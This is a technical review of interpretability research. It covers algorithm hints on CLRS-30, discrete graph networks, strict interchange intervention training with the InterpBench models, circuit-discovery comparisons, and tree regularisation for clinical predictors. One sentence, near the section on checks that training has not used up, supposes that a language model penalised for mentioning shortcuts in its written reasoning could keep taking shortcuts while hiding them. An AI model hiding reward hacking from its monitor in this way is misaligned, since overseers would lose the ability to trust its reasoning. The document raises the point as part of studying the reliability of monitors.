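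Hints are therefore mostly unnecessary for getting a high score on CLRS-30. The other reason to use them is to make the network easier to understand, which works only if the trained network actually follows the recorded steps.

### Sorted too early

In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort and plotted its output loss and hint loss separately. The output loss fell quickly, but the hint loss barely moved, and one representative hint stayed inaccurate throughout the run.

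They then applied the output decoder, which normally reads only the final vectors, to the vectors after every step. They did this for 64 lists of 16 items.

| Processor step | Lists the decoder already reads as sorted | Lists the reference algorithm has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |
| 14 | – | 5 |
| 15 | – | 64 |

Insertion sort can't finish this early because it places one item per step. (It finishes at step 14 only if the last item is the largest, which should happen in about one list in 16.) By step 4 it has sorted the first five items and hasn't reached the other eleven, yet for half the lists the network's vectors already contained the complete sorted order.

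An early answer alone wouldn't prove that the network was ignoring the algorithm, because the network could sort the list in parallel in one part of its vectors and keep track of insertion sort in another. The poor hint predictions make that unlikely, but the loss curves cover only 1,000 training steps, a tenth of the benchmark's usual number, so the hint loss might have fallen later. The experiment also doesn't identify the method the network uses instead.

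This result fits earlier experiments by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023). Their insertion-sort networks without hints had almost all of their final pointers after the first few steps, while networks with hints updated their predictions more sequentially. But the pointers that the networks with hints predicted as hints did not match their final answers well, as if the hints were a separate task.

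### Trained networks beside compiled ones

In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) made the comparison more direct for two graph algorithms by building networks known to run them. They compiled breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford into the weights of graph attention networks. In the smallest Bellman–Ford network, each node's vector has four numbers: its distance from the start, whether the algorithm has reached it, the node before it on the path, and its own index. They then trained networks of the same type on the CLRS data at least 128 times and compared the results.

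| Algorithm | Trained with hints (%) | Trained without hints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.82 | 98.74 |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.59 | 90.14 |
| Depth-first search | 11.82 | 16.49 |

(The figures with hints for the first two algorithms include runs with slightly different settings, which lowers them somewhat.)

The trained networks predicted the algorithm's states well only in the early steps. Their attention patterns barely resembled the compiled ones at the start, and resembled them even less later. Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relationship between a network's accuracy and either measure of faithfulness, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a network follows the algorithm. Both measures are indirect, since a network could run Bellman–Ford with different attention patterns. Saldyt and Kambhampati also didn't overwrite any internal values to see what changed.

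Compiling the algorithms also revealed a problem with the standard architecture. In a graph attention network, the length of a link affects how much attention a node pays to its neighbour but isn't part of what the neighbour sends. The network therefore has no natural place to add up a running distance, as Bellman–Ford does at every step. Saldyt and Kambhampati had to add two layers to do this. They suspect that trained networks without those layers leave much of the distance calculation to the decoder, which a larger penalty on the hints wouldn't fix.

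Depth-first search was hard to learn with or without hints. Two further experiments suggest that this is not because its hints are longer and more complicated. When the hints for breadth-first search recorded one neighbour at a time, which made them about as long as those for depth-first search, accuracy was still 92.90%. When the hints for depth-first search contained only the essentials, accuracy was only 11.66%. Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that gradient descent favours algorithms that can do many steps in parallel. The early sorting in the insertion-sort study is consistent with this, because a network that compares all the items at once does not need to insert them one by one.

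### Allowing only a few states

A hint loss makes it costly to leave the algorithm's path, but the network can still do so. Other designs remove the option. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, built a graph network, DNAR, with three restrictions:

- After every step, each node and each link must be in one of a small, fixed set of states. No other vector can pass to the next step.
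- Each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour, instead of a weighted mixture from all of them.
- Numbers such as link lengths stay in a separate store. They can break ties between equally good neighbours, and the discrete states can trigger simple operations on them, such as moving a number or adding two together.

The small number of states matches how an algorithm works. Breadth-first search needs only two states for nodes, such as "reached" and "not reached", and two for links. Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, uses distances that can take any value, but each is a sum of link lengths, so the network only has to learn which numbers to add and when.

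DNAR was trained on hints from six graph problems, with at most 16 nodes per graph. It got every test graph completely right, at sizes up to 1,600 nodes and with all five random seeds. On breadth-first search with 1,600-node graphs, a standard hint-trained network got 98.5% of the pointers right but no graph completely right. CLRS-30 reports accuracy on individual pointers, so a network can score well on it while almost never carrying out the algorithm correctly.

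The restrictions also make it possible to prove that the trained network runs the algorithm on a graph of any size. A node's next state depends only on its current state, the states of its links and the one message it receives. These all come from finite sets, so Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could list every combination and check that the network responds as the algorithm would. To complete the proof, they checked that the network always uses the stored numbers to break ties correctly. As with the relative-position program in ALTA's parity test, small examples can cover every rule.

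Both the restrictions and the hints were necessary. The same network without discrete states did no better than the baselines, and the discrete network trained without hints never learned breadth-first search perfectly, even after a search over settings. The discrete states made this second failure easier to understand. A network with $k$ states tended to use them to record each node's distance from the start, which worked for distances up to about $k$ and failed beyond that.

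### Insertion sort as a set of roles

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted this design to insertion sort. The items form a chain, and each can exchange messages and values only with its immediate neighbours. Every node has one of six roles. The roles $i$ and $k$ mark the left and right items being compared. The role $j$ marks the end of the part that the algorithm is currently sorting, and "next" marks the node that will become $j$ afterwards. A node can also be both $j$ and $k$, or have none of these roles. In this version, each step is a single comparison, so one insertion can take several steps. The table shows the network inserting the 3 in the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7.

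| Step | List | 1st node | 2nd node | 3rd node | 4th node | 5th node | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 4 6 3 7 | – | – | $i$ | $j$ and $k$ | next | 6 > 3, swap |
| 2 | 2 4 3 6 7 | – | $i$ | $k$ | $j$ | next | 4 > 3, swap |
| 3 | 2 3 4 6 7 | $i$ | $k$ | – | $j$ | next | 2 < 3, stop |
| 4 | 2 3 4 6 7 | – | – | – | $i$ | $j$ and $k$ | start on the 7 |

The network learns when neighbours should swap values and how the roles change. It doesn't learn to compare numbers, because each link comes with a bit that gives the result of the comparison. During training, the network receives the correct roles and values at every step and predicts only the next ones. During testing, it has to continue from its own predictions.

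After training only on lists of 16 items, the network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 items correctly, and all of its intermediate roles were correct too. At these lengths it carries out insertion sort, and a reader can follow the sort by reading the roles.

Discrete states and step-by-step targets weren't enough to achieve this, however. At step 3 in the table, the comparison that ends the insertion happens at the far left, but the node that must respond to it is at the far right. The network therefore has a virtual node, which collects information from every link and broadcasts it to all the items. At first the network sorted 0% of lists correctly, even at the training length. It worked only after Mylonas and Spyropoulos added a loss that trains the virtual node directly to predict whether the insertion continues or ends. In principle, the loss on the roles should have been enough,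 since the roles can't be right unless the virtual node detects the end of an insertion.

Their evidence for much longer lists is weaker than DNAR's. The virtual node still uses ordinary softmax attention over all the links, and softmax tends to spread its weight more thinly as the number of candidates grows. The perfect scores at 128 show no sign of this, but it could still happen at 10,000.

### A penalty or a constraint

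A soft penalty on hints is easy to add to almost any network and requires only a recording of the algorithm's steps. So far, the evidence suggests it doesn't reliably produce a network that follows the recording. It's unclear how much of this comes from the penalty being too small. The insertion-sort study used the benchmark's standard loss and didn't try weighting the hints more heavily, which would at least have shown whether the baseline can follow them.

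Networks with hard constraints have executed algorithms faithfully, but only with detailed supervision as well, and someone has to design the constraints. For insertion sort, Mylonas and Spyropoulos supplied the chain, the six roles, the result of every comparison, the correct state after every step and the signal that ends each insertion. The network only had to learn a short table of rules that a programmer could have written. They acknowledge this trade-off and say their method is specific to insertion sort. DNAR is more general, since one architecture handles six problems, but it can't average over a node's neighbours in a single step, so it can't directly implement some CLRS algorithms. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) reports that DNAR also generalises poorly to optimisation problems that require approximate answers.

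Mohsenvand's work suggests that a network needs less built-in knowledge to get exact answers than to execute an algorithm faithfully. One version of that network passes only yes-or-no bits from step to step and trains on answers alone. It got every test input right on 9 of the 12 CLRS tasks whose answers depend only on how the input numbers compare. The 9 include depth-first search, which it also performed perfectly on graphs of 128 nodes. Mohsenvand still set some parts by hand for particular tasks, but no loss trains the bits to match the textbook algorithm's states. Someone trying to understand this network would have to work out what each bit means, whereas the roles in the insertion-sort network are named from the start.

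If the only goal is a network that runs a known algorithm faithfully, compiling the algorithm into weights is simpler than training. Training makes more sense when the network has to work with other learned parts, as in a route planner that must estimate travel times from raw traffic data. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova leave such uses to future work and note that the field has no established benchmark for them. Starting this training from compiled weights is risky, because further training moved some of Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks away from the correct solution, as it did with one of the hand-written game-playing networks.

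## Audits of whether the network uses the imposed structure

A matching loss constrains only the parts of the network that it compares with the reference algorithm. Training could make those parts match while other parts compute some or all of the answer, as seems to have happened in the insertion-sort networks that had the sorted order earlier than the algorithm would. Someone who read only the matched parts would then get a tidy explanation of a computation that the network doesn't rely on.

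A low IIT loss rules out the case where the output doesn't depend on the aligned units at all, because swapping their values would then change nothing and the loss would stay high. But the IIT loss never swaps anything outside the alignment map, so a low loss doesn't show that the units outside it have no effect on the output.

### A leak that perfect scores hide

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, illustrate the gap with a network that should compute $3x + 2$. It has three nodes, and only one of them is aligned with the causal model. The following weights are one way to produce the problem:

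$$h_1 = 3x + 2, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 - h_3$$

The output is correct for every $x$. Now take a base of 1 and a source of 4. Swapping the aligned node $h_1$ gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, exactly as in the causal model, and the same holds for every other pair, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But swapping $h_2$, which has no role in the algorithm, changes the output from 5 to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. (Swapping $h_2$ and $h_3$ together hides the problem again, because the two 4s cancel.)

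This leak does no harm while the network runs normally, but it would mislead anyone who used the algorithm to predict the effect of damaging or editing $h_2$. In a larger network, the unaligned nodes may also hold part of the computation that the aligned nodes should contain.

### Strict IIT

Gupta and colleagues' remedy, strict IIT, adds a strictness loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\; \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}, b, s, U)\Big)$$

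Here $U$ is a node outside the alignment map and $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base input. A node with no role in the algorithm shouldn't affect the answer, so the target stays the same whatever value the node receives. In the example, swapping $h_2$ gives 8 instead of the target 5, so training would shrink the weight on $h_2$.

For each pair of inputs, the original recipe makes three updates to the network's weights:

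1. Apply the ordinary IIT loss to a randomly chosen variable of the causal model.
2. Apply the strictness loss to a randomly chosen unaligned node.
3. Apply the task loss to the base input, without any swap.

The IIT and task losses have a weight of 1, and the strictness loss has a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. In a short test on four tasks, a strictness weight of 0.5 usually worked best. Lower weights let the unaligned nodes affect the output more, while higher ones made the aligned nodes follow the causal model less accurately, so there is some trade-off between these two goals, at least early in training.

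By design, the strictness loss does not penalize a node that adds the same amount to the output on every input, because swapping the node's value for an identical one changes nothing. The loss also covers only inputs like those in training, so a node could be constant on those inputs but vary on others.

### The audit

Gupta and colleagues used this method to build InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose algorithms are known in advance. The causal models for the 16 main networks are Tracr programs for tasks such as removing repeated tokens or flagging spam keywords. The InterpBench networks have up to four attention heads per layer, compared with the usual one or two in Tracr's own networks, which leaves some heads with no assigned role.

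The team trained each main network until it reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy and 100% strict interchange intervention accuracy on a validation set. The strict measure is the share of swaps of unaligned nodes that leave the output unchanged. For comparison, they trained IIT networks in the same way but with the strictness weight set to 0, and these also reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

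They then measured each node's effect, the share of swaps after which the network's answer is wrong for the base input:

$$\mathrm{effect}(V) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}, b, s, V) \neq y_b\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. A node outside the circuit (the set of components that run the program) should have an effect of 0. A node inside it should have about the same effect as its counterpart in the compiled model, which can be well below 1, because many swaps bring in a value that leads to the same answer.

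The IIT networks failed this test because nodes outside the circuit often changed the output, even though the aligned nodes scored perfectly. Geiger and colleagues' original IIT experiments scored only the aligned parts, so similar effects from other parts could have gone unnoticed.

Strict IIT nearly eliminated the leaks. In 12 of the 16 main networks, no node outside the circuit had a measurable effect, and the largest effect in the other four was 0.09. But this part of the audit is only partly independent of the training, because an unaligned node's effect is essentially the share of swaps that fail under the strict accuracy measure, and training had just raised that measure to 100%. The result shows that training worked and carried over to new inputs, but the failure of the IIT networks is more surprising.

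### Other ways to remove a node

Gupta and colleagues also removed nodes in ways that training hadn't covered. Mean ablation replaces a node's value with its average over the dataset, and zero ablation replaces it with zero. The table gives the effect of the most influential node outside the circuit, then the network's accuracy when all nodes outside the circuit are mean-ablated together.

| Task | Swap | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Accuracy with all outside nodes mean-ablated (%) |
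|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's so far | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.0 |
| Opening minus closing brackets, as fractions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 52.5 |
| Returning the input unchanged | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 63.2 |
| Extracting unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 88.9 |
| Flagging spam keywords | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100.0 |
| Finding the trend in a list of numbers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95.9 |

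Mean ablation of single nodes agrees with the swaps, but zero ablation does not. In half of the 16 networks, at least one outside node has some effect when zeroed. In the bracket network, zeroing the median outside node changes 75% of the answers.

The constant contributions that the strictness loss permits would explain this, because replacing a contribution with its average preserves any constant part, while replacing it with zero removes it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes the same effect in the network that Tracr compiles to compute the fraction of x's. One connection carries only information about positions, which is the same for both inputs, so swapping its value between them changes nothing. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under swaps, which means a "true circuit" is defined only relative to an ablation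 method. A constant carries no information about the input, so it can't be a hidden route to the answer.

Ordinary language models may be less sensitive to the choice between mean and zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the accuracy losses under the two methods are highly correlated in these models. The comparison is loose because that experiment removed the circuits themselves, not the components around them.

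The results in the last column are harder to explain away, because mean ablation keeps the constants. In the copying network, each outside node has almost no effect on its own, but replacing all of them with their means at once lowers accuracy to 63.2%. On the fraction-of-x's task, accuracy falls to zero with an allowed error of 0.05, and is still only 84.1% with an allowed error of 0.25, which is large for an answer between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changing many nodes together puts the network into states it never normally reaches. Another plausible explanation is backup behaviour, in which one unaligned node makes up for another that has been swapped, and which single swaps can't detect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns of a related problem in networks with redundant components, where a small circuit can appear to explain everything while missing parts that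 contribute.

For InterpBench's later models, Gupta and colleagues changed the strictness loss to discourage backups. They chose each unaligned node with 50% probability and swapped all the chosen nodes together. Swapping random subsets would also detect the $3x + 2$ leak, since half the time they include exactly one of $h_2$ and $h_3$. They also summed the three losses before updating the weights, which made training more stable.

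### Testing other tools on known answers

Strict IIT has mainly been used so far to make test cases for circuit discovery, the automatic search for the parts of a trained network that perform a task. Researchers had mostly scored circuit discovery tools against circuits that people had worked out by hand, and those circuits may be wrong. One popular example is the circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". When Gupta and colleagues measured the effects of nodes in GPT-2 small on its output, some nodes outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

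They compared five tools on the 16 main networks, including these:

- **ACDC** works backwards from the output. It intervenes on one connection at a time and discards the connection if the output barely changes.
- **Subnetwork probing** uses gradient descent to learn which nodes to keep, with a penalty that favours keeping few.
- **Edge attribution patching** estimates the importance of all connections at once from gradients. A second version, with integrated gradients, averages the gradients over several points to get a better estimate.

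The score, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. In an earlier comparison, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), ACDC scored higher than a version of subnetwork probing that selects connections on all three language tasks when the tools measured changes in the network's output probabilities. But when they used the task's loss, ACDC scored lower on two of the three, with 0.46 against 0.81 on one of them.

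On InterpBench, ACDC clearly beat ordinary subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time, compared with only 54% against the connection-based version of subnetwork probing. ACDC wasn't significantly different from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, but with 16 networks, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two tools are equally good.

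It is less clear how far this ranking applies to ordinary networks. The gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because training continued until both accuracies reached 100%. Small gradients would make subnetwork probing and the simpler form of attribution patching less effective, since both depend on gradients. ACDC instead tests connections with interventions, and the networks had been trained to respond cleanly to interventions. Integrated gradients performed well despite the small gradients, so they don't prevent every gradient-based tool from working, but part of ACDC's lead could still come from how these networks were trained.

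The program's circuit, which serves as the answer key, may also contain errors. For the copying task, it includes a node whose measured effect is 0, so a tool that correctly left the node out would be marked wrong. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three tools on the same 16 networks and found that missed connections made up 72% to 81% of their errors. Some of these may be errors in the answer key rather than connections the tools should have included.

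The key also describes the network only at the level of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. Two networks could place the same variable in the same head but compute it differently, for example by having the head attend to different positions or copy different information. The key is still a large gain over an ordinary network for a reader who wants to know which component does what, but it doesn't explain how each component works.

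### From 16 models to 86

InterpBench has since grown to 86 models: the 16 main ones, one for indirect object identification, 10 based on the team's own programs, and 59 based on programs from *TracrBench*. A language model correctly wrote 49 of the 121 RASP programs in *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), and people wrote the rest.

The 84 models built from RASP programs are less varied than their number suggests. When Tan, Maynard and colleagues assembled training data for a circuit-discovery tool in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), they kept only 35 of them. They excluded one because the released network was defective and another 48 because each had the same circuit as one of eight models already included. Many of the later programs change each number separately, such as by cubing it or taking its sine. Tracr can do this with a single lookup, so it isn't surprising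 that their circuits coincide.

Tan and colleagues also tried strict IIT on 30 further programs from TracrBench. They discarded 21 because the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one because the program didn't compile in time. These programs may have been harder than average, since InterpBench had already used 59 from the same source. There is also no comparison with networks trained on the task alone. Still, the main models' perfect accuracies come from networks that passed a filter, and strict IIT evidently doesn't always produce a network that passes.

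Training can take many hours even for small networks. Gupta and colleagues' models usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU. *MIB* (2025), another interpretability benchmark, includes a strict IIT network for indirect object identification that took 70 hours to train on a faster GPU. That network has six layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, compared with GPT-2 small's twelve layers and 768 dimensions.

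Strict IIT networks resemble ordinary networks more than compiled ones do. On the task of computing the fraction of x's, their weights have nearly the same distribution as those of a network trained only on the task, whereas most weights in the Tracr-compiled network are zero. But each InterpBench model performs only one task, so a head the task doesn't need can be silenced with little harm. A language model performs thousands of tasks with shared components. The strictness loss would have to silence a component for one task without harming performance on the others, and nobody seems to have shown that this works at scale.

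### When the score becomes the target

Researchers designed interchange intervention accuracy to test explanations of networks that someone else had trained. IIT made it a training objective, and strict IIT did the same with the effects of unaligned nodes. After such training, a good score on either measure shows that training succeeded, but it is weaker evidence of whatever the measure was originally a proxy for.

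*Whose Effect Is It?* gives the clearest measurements of how an objective can inflate the measured effect. It examines the directions that distributed alignment search learns to swap. For comparison, Tanyel and Ayvaz swap the whole state at the same place. This swap needs no training, so it shows how much of an effect the network itself passes through that place.

Swapping part of a network's state can change the output more than swapping all of it. Suppose that switching inputs changes a two-number state by (1, 0), and that the output is the sum of the two numbers. Swapping the whole state raises the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the state by about (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by 1.207. This swap changes the second number by 0.354, even though switching inputs doesn't change it at all. Also swapping along the perpendicular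 direction would undo that change and lower the output by 0.207, bringing the total effect back to 1. An objective that rewards larger effects favours the first direction because it leaves out this reduction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found in fourteen language models that directions trained with cross-entropy can have a larger effect than the whole state. Just before the output, this happened in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the directions' effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the training objective, to match the whole state's effect, the directions' effect was typically within about 3% of it.

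The gap can be wider inside the network. In one small model reading a movie review, swapping the whole state at a verb in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of switching the entire input, while swapping the learned direction there produced 86%. The authors also found thousands of places where a learned direction had a significant effect and the whole state did not, although most of those effects were small.

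This inflation can arise in methods that learn directions along with the weights, as the fine-tuning of CLIP did, but not in IIT with a fixed map, which swaps all the aligned units and has no direction to choose. Testing on fresh pairs doesn't remove it. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses separate pairs to fit, calibrate and test its alignments, which protects against overfitting to particular pairs. But in Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, the excess usually persisted on held-out examples of the same kind, because the learned direction pushes all of them the same way.

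A similar problem could arise when monitoring a language model's written reasoning. If training penalised the model for every shortcut it mentioned, it could learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

### Checks that training hasn't used up

Whether a check is independent depends on how the network was trained. For the 16 main InterpBench models, removing all unaligned nodes together was informative because training had swapped them only one at a time. The later models' loss includes joint swaps, so passing the same test is weaker evidence. Neither training recipe uses zero ablation, but that test can't distinguish the removal of hidden computation from the removal of harmless constants. Tracr-injection's noise test was also weak because training had already prepared the network for it.

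A property that no loss directly trains for is better evidence. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each program, they used Gupta and colleagues' technique to produce 100 networks with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate.

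They then tested how well a linear map could turn one network's activations into another's. Their measure, congruity, is near 1 when these similarities don't distinguish the two networks' algorithms and near 0 when they do. It was high for networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks in the sorting group, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The activations therefore differed recognisably by algorithm, even though the training never compared one trained network with another. This doesn't prove that every step of the program is present, since networks can share an encoding and use it differently.

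Swapping the whole state takes little compute and gives a baseline for swaps along learned directions. If swapping along the learned direction has a larger effect, the excess shouldn't count as evidence that the variable is there. If swapping the whole state has no effect, a successful swap along the learned direction doesn't show that the network uses that location. Deleting the direction, as in the test for parasite features, also checks whether the task depends on it.

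Testing on unfamiliar inputs is informative under almost any training recipe, provided that the algorithm gives a definite prediction for them. For example, Tracr-injection's counting network failed when every y in the input was replaced with a z. InterpBench's perfect scores don't show how its networks handle unfamiliar inputs, because Gupta and colleagues drew the validation inputs at random from the same distribution as the training inputs.

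## Studies that match only the outputs of a tree, a rule set or a Bayesian model

Some training methods compare only a network's answers with those of a known procedure. They are easy to apply because nobody has to decide which part of the network should carry which variable. But the matching loss is the same for any two networks that give the same answers, so no choice of λ can make it favor the one that works more like the procedure internally. Any internal resemblance has to come from something else, such as a task that leaves few other ways to get the answers right.

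### Penalising the length of a decision tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, wanted networks that a person can simulate, meaning that the person can work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time. Nobody can do this with a network of even a few dozen units, but most people can do it with a small decision tree, which asks a few yes-or-no questions about the input and then gives an answer. Their method, tree regularisation, therefore penalises a network if it takes a long tree to imitate it:

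1. Run the network on the training inputs and round each prediction to yes or no.
2. Fit a decision tree to these predictions, not to the correct answers.
3. Count the questions the tree asks about each input, and take the average. This is the average path length, Ω(W), where W stands for the network's weights.

Suppose a tree answers "no" for half of the inputs after one question and for a quarter after two, and needs three questions for the rest. Its average path length is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75 questions. Wu and colleagues preferred this measure to the total number of questions in the tree, which would heavily penalize a tree that needs few questions for most patients but a long branch for a few.

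Gradient descent can't use Ω directly, because fitting a tree isn't a differentiable operation. They therefore trained a second, much smaller network, with 25 hidden units in the toy experiments, to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. Its training examples are pairs of a weight setting and the true path length at that setting. The main network supplies some of these pairs as it trains, and random weights and extra training runs supply more. The estimate $\hat\Omega$ is differentiable, so it can go into the loss:

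$$\min_W \; \sum_n \mathrm{loss}\big(y_n, \hat{y}_n(W)\big) + \lambda\,\hat\Omega(W)$$

Although $\hat\Omega$ takes the weights as its input, the quantity it estimates depends only on the network's answers.

The target can be any small tree, so the researchers choose only the kind of algorithm before training. The fitted tree changes as the weights change, and the researchers read off the particular tree at the end. With a compiled program, they would know the exact algorithm before training starts.

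In a synthetic test, a recurrent network read sequences with 14 yes-or-no features at each step. The right answer was "yes" only when the first feature was on and a hidden process was in its first state. In that state, the fourth feature was on half the time and the fifth was always off. With a strong penalty, the fitted tree answered "yes" only if the first and fourth features were on and the fifth was off, which is about as close to the true rule as a tree can get with three questions. At one strong penalty setting, seven of ten training runs produced trees with exactly the same structure.

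On this task, a moderate penalty shortened the path length without lowering the AUC, which is the chance that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). Without the penalty, a network with 20 units had an AUC of 0.93 and a path length of 37. With λ at 7,000, the AUC was 0.94 and the path length was 22. With λ at 10,000, they fell to 0.83 and 3.4.

### The clinical results

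One clinical test used hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. A single network predicted five outcomes, including death in hospital and the need for mechanical ventilation, from 35 vital signs and laboratory results. The path lengths below are totals for the five trees.

| Model | AUC, ventilation | AUC, death in hospital | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, no penalty | 0.88 | 0.73 | 94.2 |
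| 100 units, λ = 70 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 61.0 |
| 100 units, λ = 2,000 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 48.2 |
| 100 units, λ = 5,000 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 26.1 |
| 100 units, λ = 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 13.4 |
| 5 units, no penalty | 0.88 | 0.74 | 45.4 |
| Decision tree trained on the correct answers | 0.85 | 0.70 | 76.2 |

A mild penalty shortened the trees by a third without reducing accuracy, but networks whose trees had about five questions per outcome were much less accurate. Wu and colleagues emphasise that when the trees are short, their networks outperform those with standard penalties on the size of the weights, and their plots support this. In the row for five units, however, an ordinary network was more accurate than the large network at λ = 2,000 and had shorter trees. That counts against the method, but it didn't hold everywhere. On records of 53,236 patients with HIV, a five-unit network predicted poor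 adherence to treatment with an AUC of only 0.65, while a penalised network with 100 units reached 0.70 with shorter trees.

Wu and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which the penalised network only corrects the predictions of a hidden Markov model. This simpler model assigns each hour to one of a fixed number of states. The hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 for ventilation with a total path length of 28, but that length covers only the correction, so a reader would also have to understand the hidden Markov model's 50 states.

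A short tree is useful only if it gives the same answers as the network. Fidelity, the share of test cases where they agree, ranged from 0.81 for death in hospital to 0.93 for several other outcomes. It was 0.90 for ventilation, so the tree gives a different answer from the network in about one case in ten. These scores are harder to interpret when an outcome is rare, because if the network nearly always answers "no", a tree that always answers "no" will have high fidelity.

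The penalty rewards trees for being short but not for being accurate. Fixed settings for fitting the tree are supposed to keep it close to the network, but on the clinical data each leaf had to cover at least 1,000 training examples, which rules out fine distinctions. The trees also seem to use only the measurements from a single time step, while a recurrent network can carry information forward from earlier hours. If so, the trees don't represent the network's memory.

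### A separate tree for each group of patients

One small tree may poorly describe a network that has to treat different kinds of patients differently. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) let experts divide the inputs into regions, such as levels of organ failure, and fitted a tree in each region.

Adding up the path lengths worked badly because training could lower the sum by giving every patient in an easy region the same answer while a harder region stayed complicated. Penalising only the region with the longest paths fixed this, but the path lengths in two regions then tended to alternately grow and shrink, and training took about nine times as long. The final version uses the sparsemax function to spread the penalty over only the few most complicated regions.

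In a toy task with five regions, the network with the regional penalty classified 93.1% of test points correctly with an average path length of 8.2. A network with the single-tree penalty got 84.5% with an average path length of 6.3, and one without any penalty got 83.0% with 17.9. The researchers had supplied the regional network with the locations where the true rule changed, which gave it an advantage. On four public datasets, where an automatic clustering method chose the regions, the regional penalty still gave the best accuracy among networks with short paths. Fidelity on those datasets and the two clinical ones was between 0.88 and 0.91, similar to the earlier results.

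### What doctors made of the trees

Wu and colleagues showed the original sepsis trees to a specialist. He found the ventilation tree sensible because its questions concerned breathing. The tree for death in hospital surprised him because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk of dying and some young patients with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about information missing from the data, the kind of fault that a readable model is supposed to help people find.

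Later feedback was similar. In Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, an intensive-care doctor checked nine regional trees against the factors he would expect and suggested a better way to divide the patients. An HIV specialist was able to work through the trees by hand. He also compared two trees for high-risk patients and preferred the one from a regularised network to the one trained directly on the data, because its questions captured more about the virus's genetics.

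These are comments from individual doctors who knew what they were being shown. A controlled test would give the tree to some readers and not to others, then count how often each group predicts the network's answer for a new patient. No such test seems to exist for tree regularisation or the other methods in this section. Path length serves as a substitute, based on a guess that people find shorter paths easier to follow.

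### A rule about the word "but"

Tree regularisation lets training determine the tree. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, instead supplied a specific rule. Their main task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and under their rule a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the same sentiment as B.

The method builds a teacher from the network itself. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the network gives to answer $y$, and let $r(x, y)$ measure, from 0 to 1, how well that answer satisfies the rule. With a single rule, the teacher's probability is

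$$q(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\, e^{-C\,(1 - r(x,y))}$$

with C = 6 in the experiments. Suppose the network gives "the acting is fine, but the plot is dull" a 60% chance of being positive, and gives "the plot is dull" on its own a 10% chance. By Hu and colleagues' definition, the rule value is then 0.55 for "positive" and 0.95 for "negative". The exponential multiplies the 60% by 0.067 and the remaining 40% by 0.741. After rescaling, the teacher gives the sentence only a 12% chance of being positive.

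The network then trains like the student in ordinary distillation, except that the researchers rebuild the teacher at every update and raise the weight of its answers from zero as training goes on. At test time they can use the student alone, or apply the rule once more and use the teacher's answer, a step called projection.

The reported accuracy was 87.2% for the ordinary network, 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the teacher. Applying the rule to an ordinary trained network gave only 87.9%, so the student's weights seemed to encode the rule. If they did, the student should follow the rule without enforcement.

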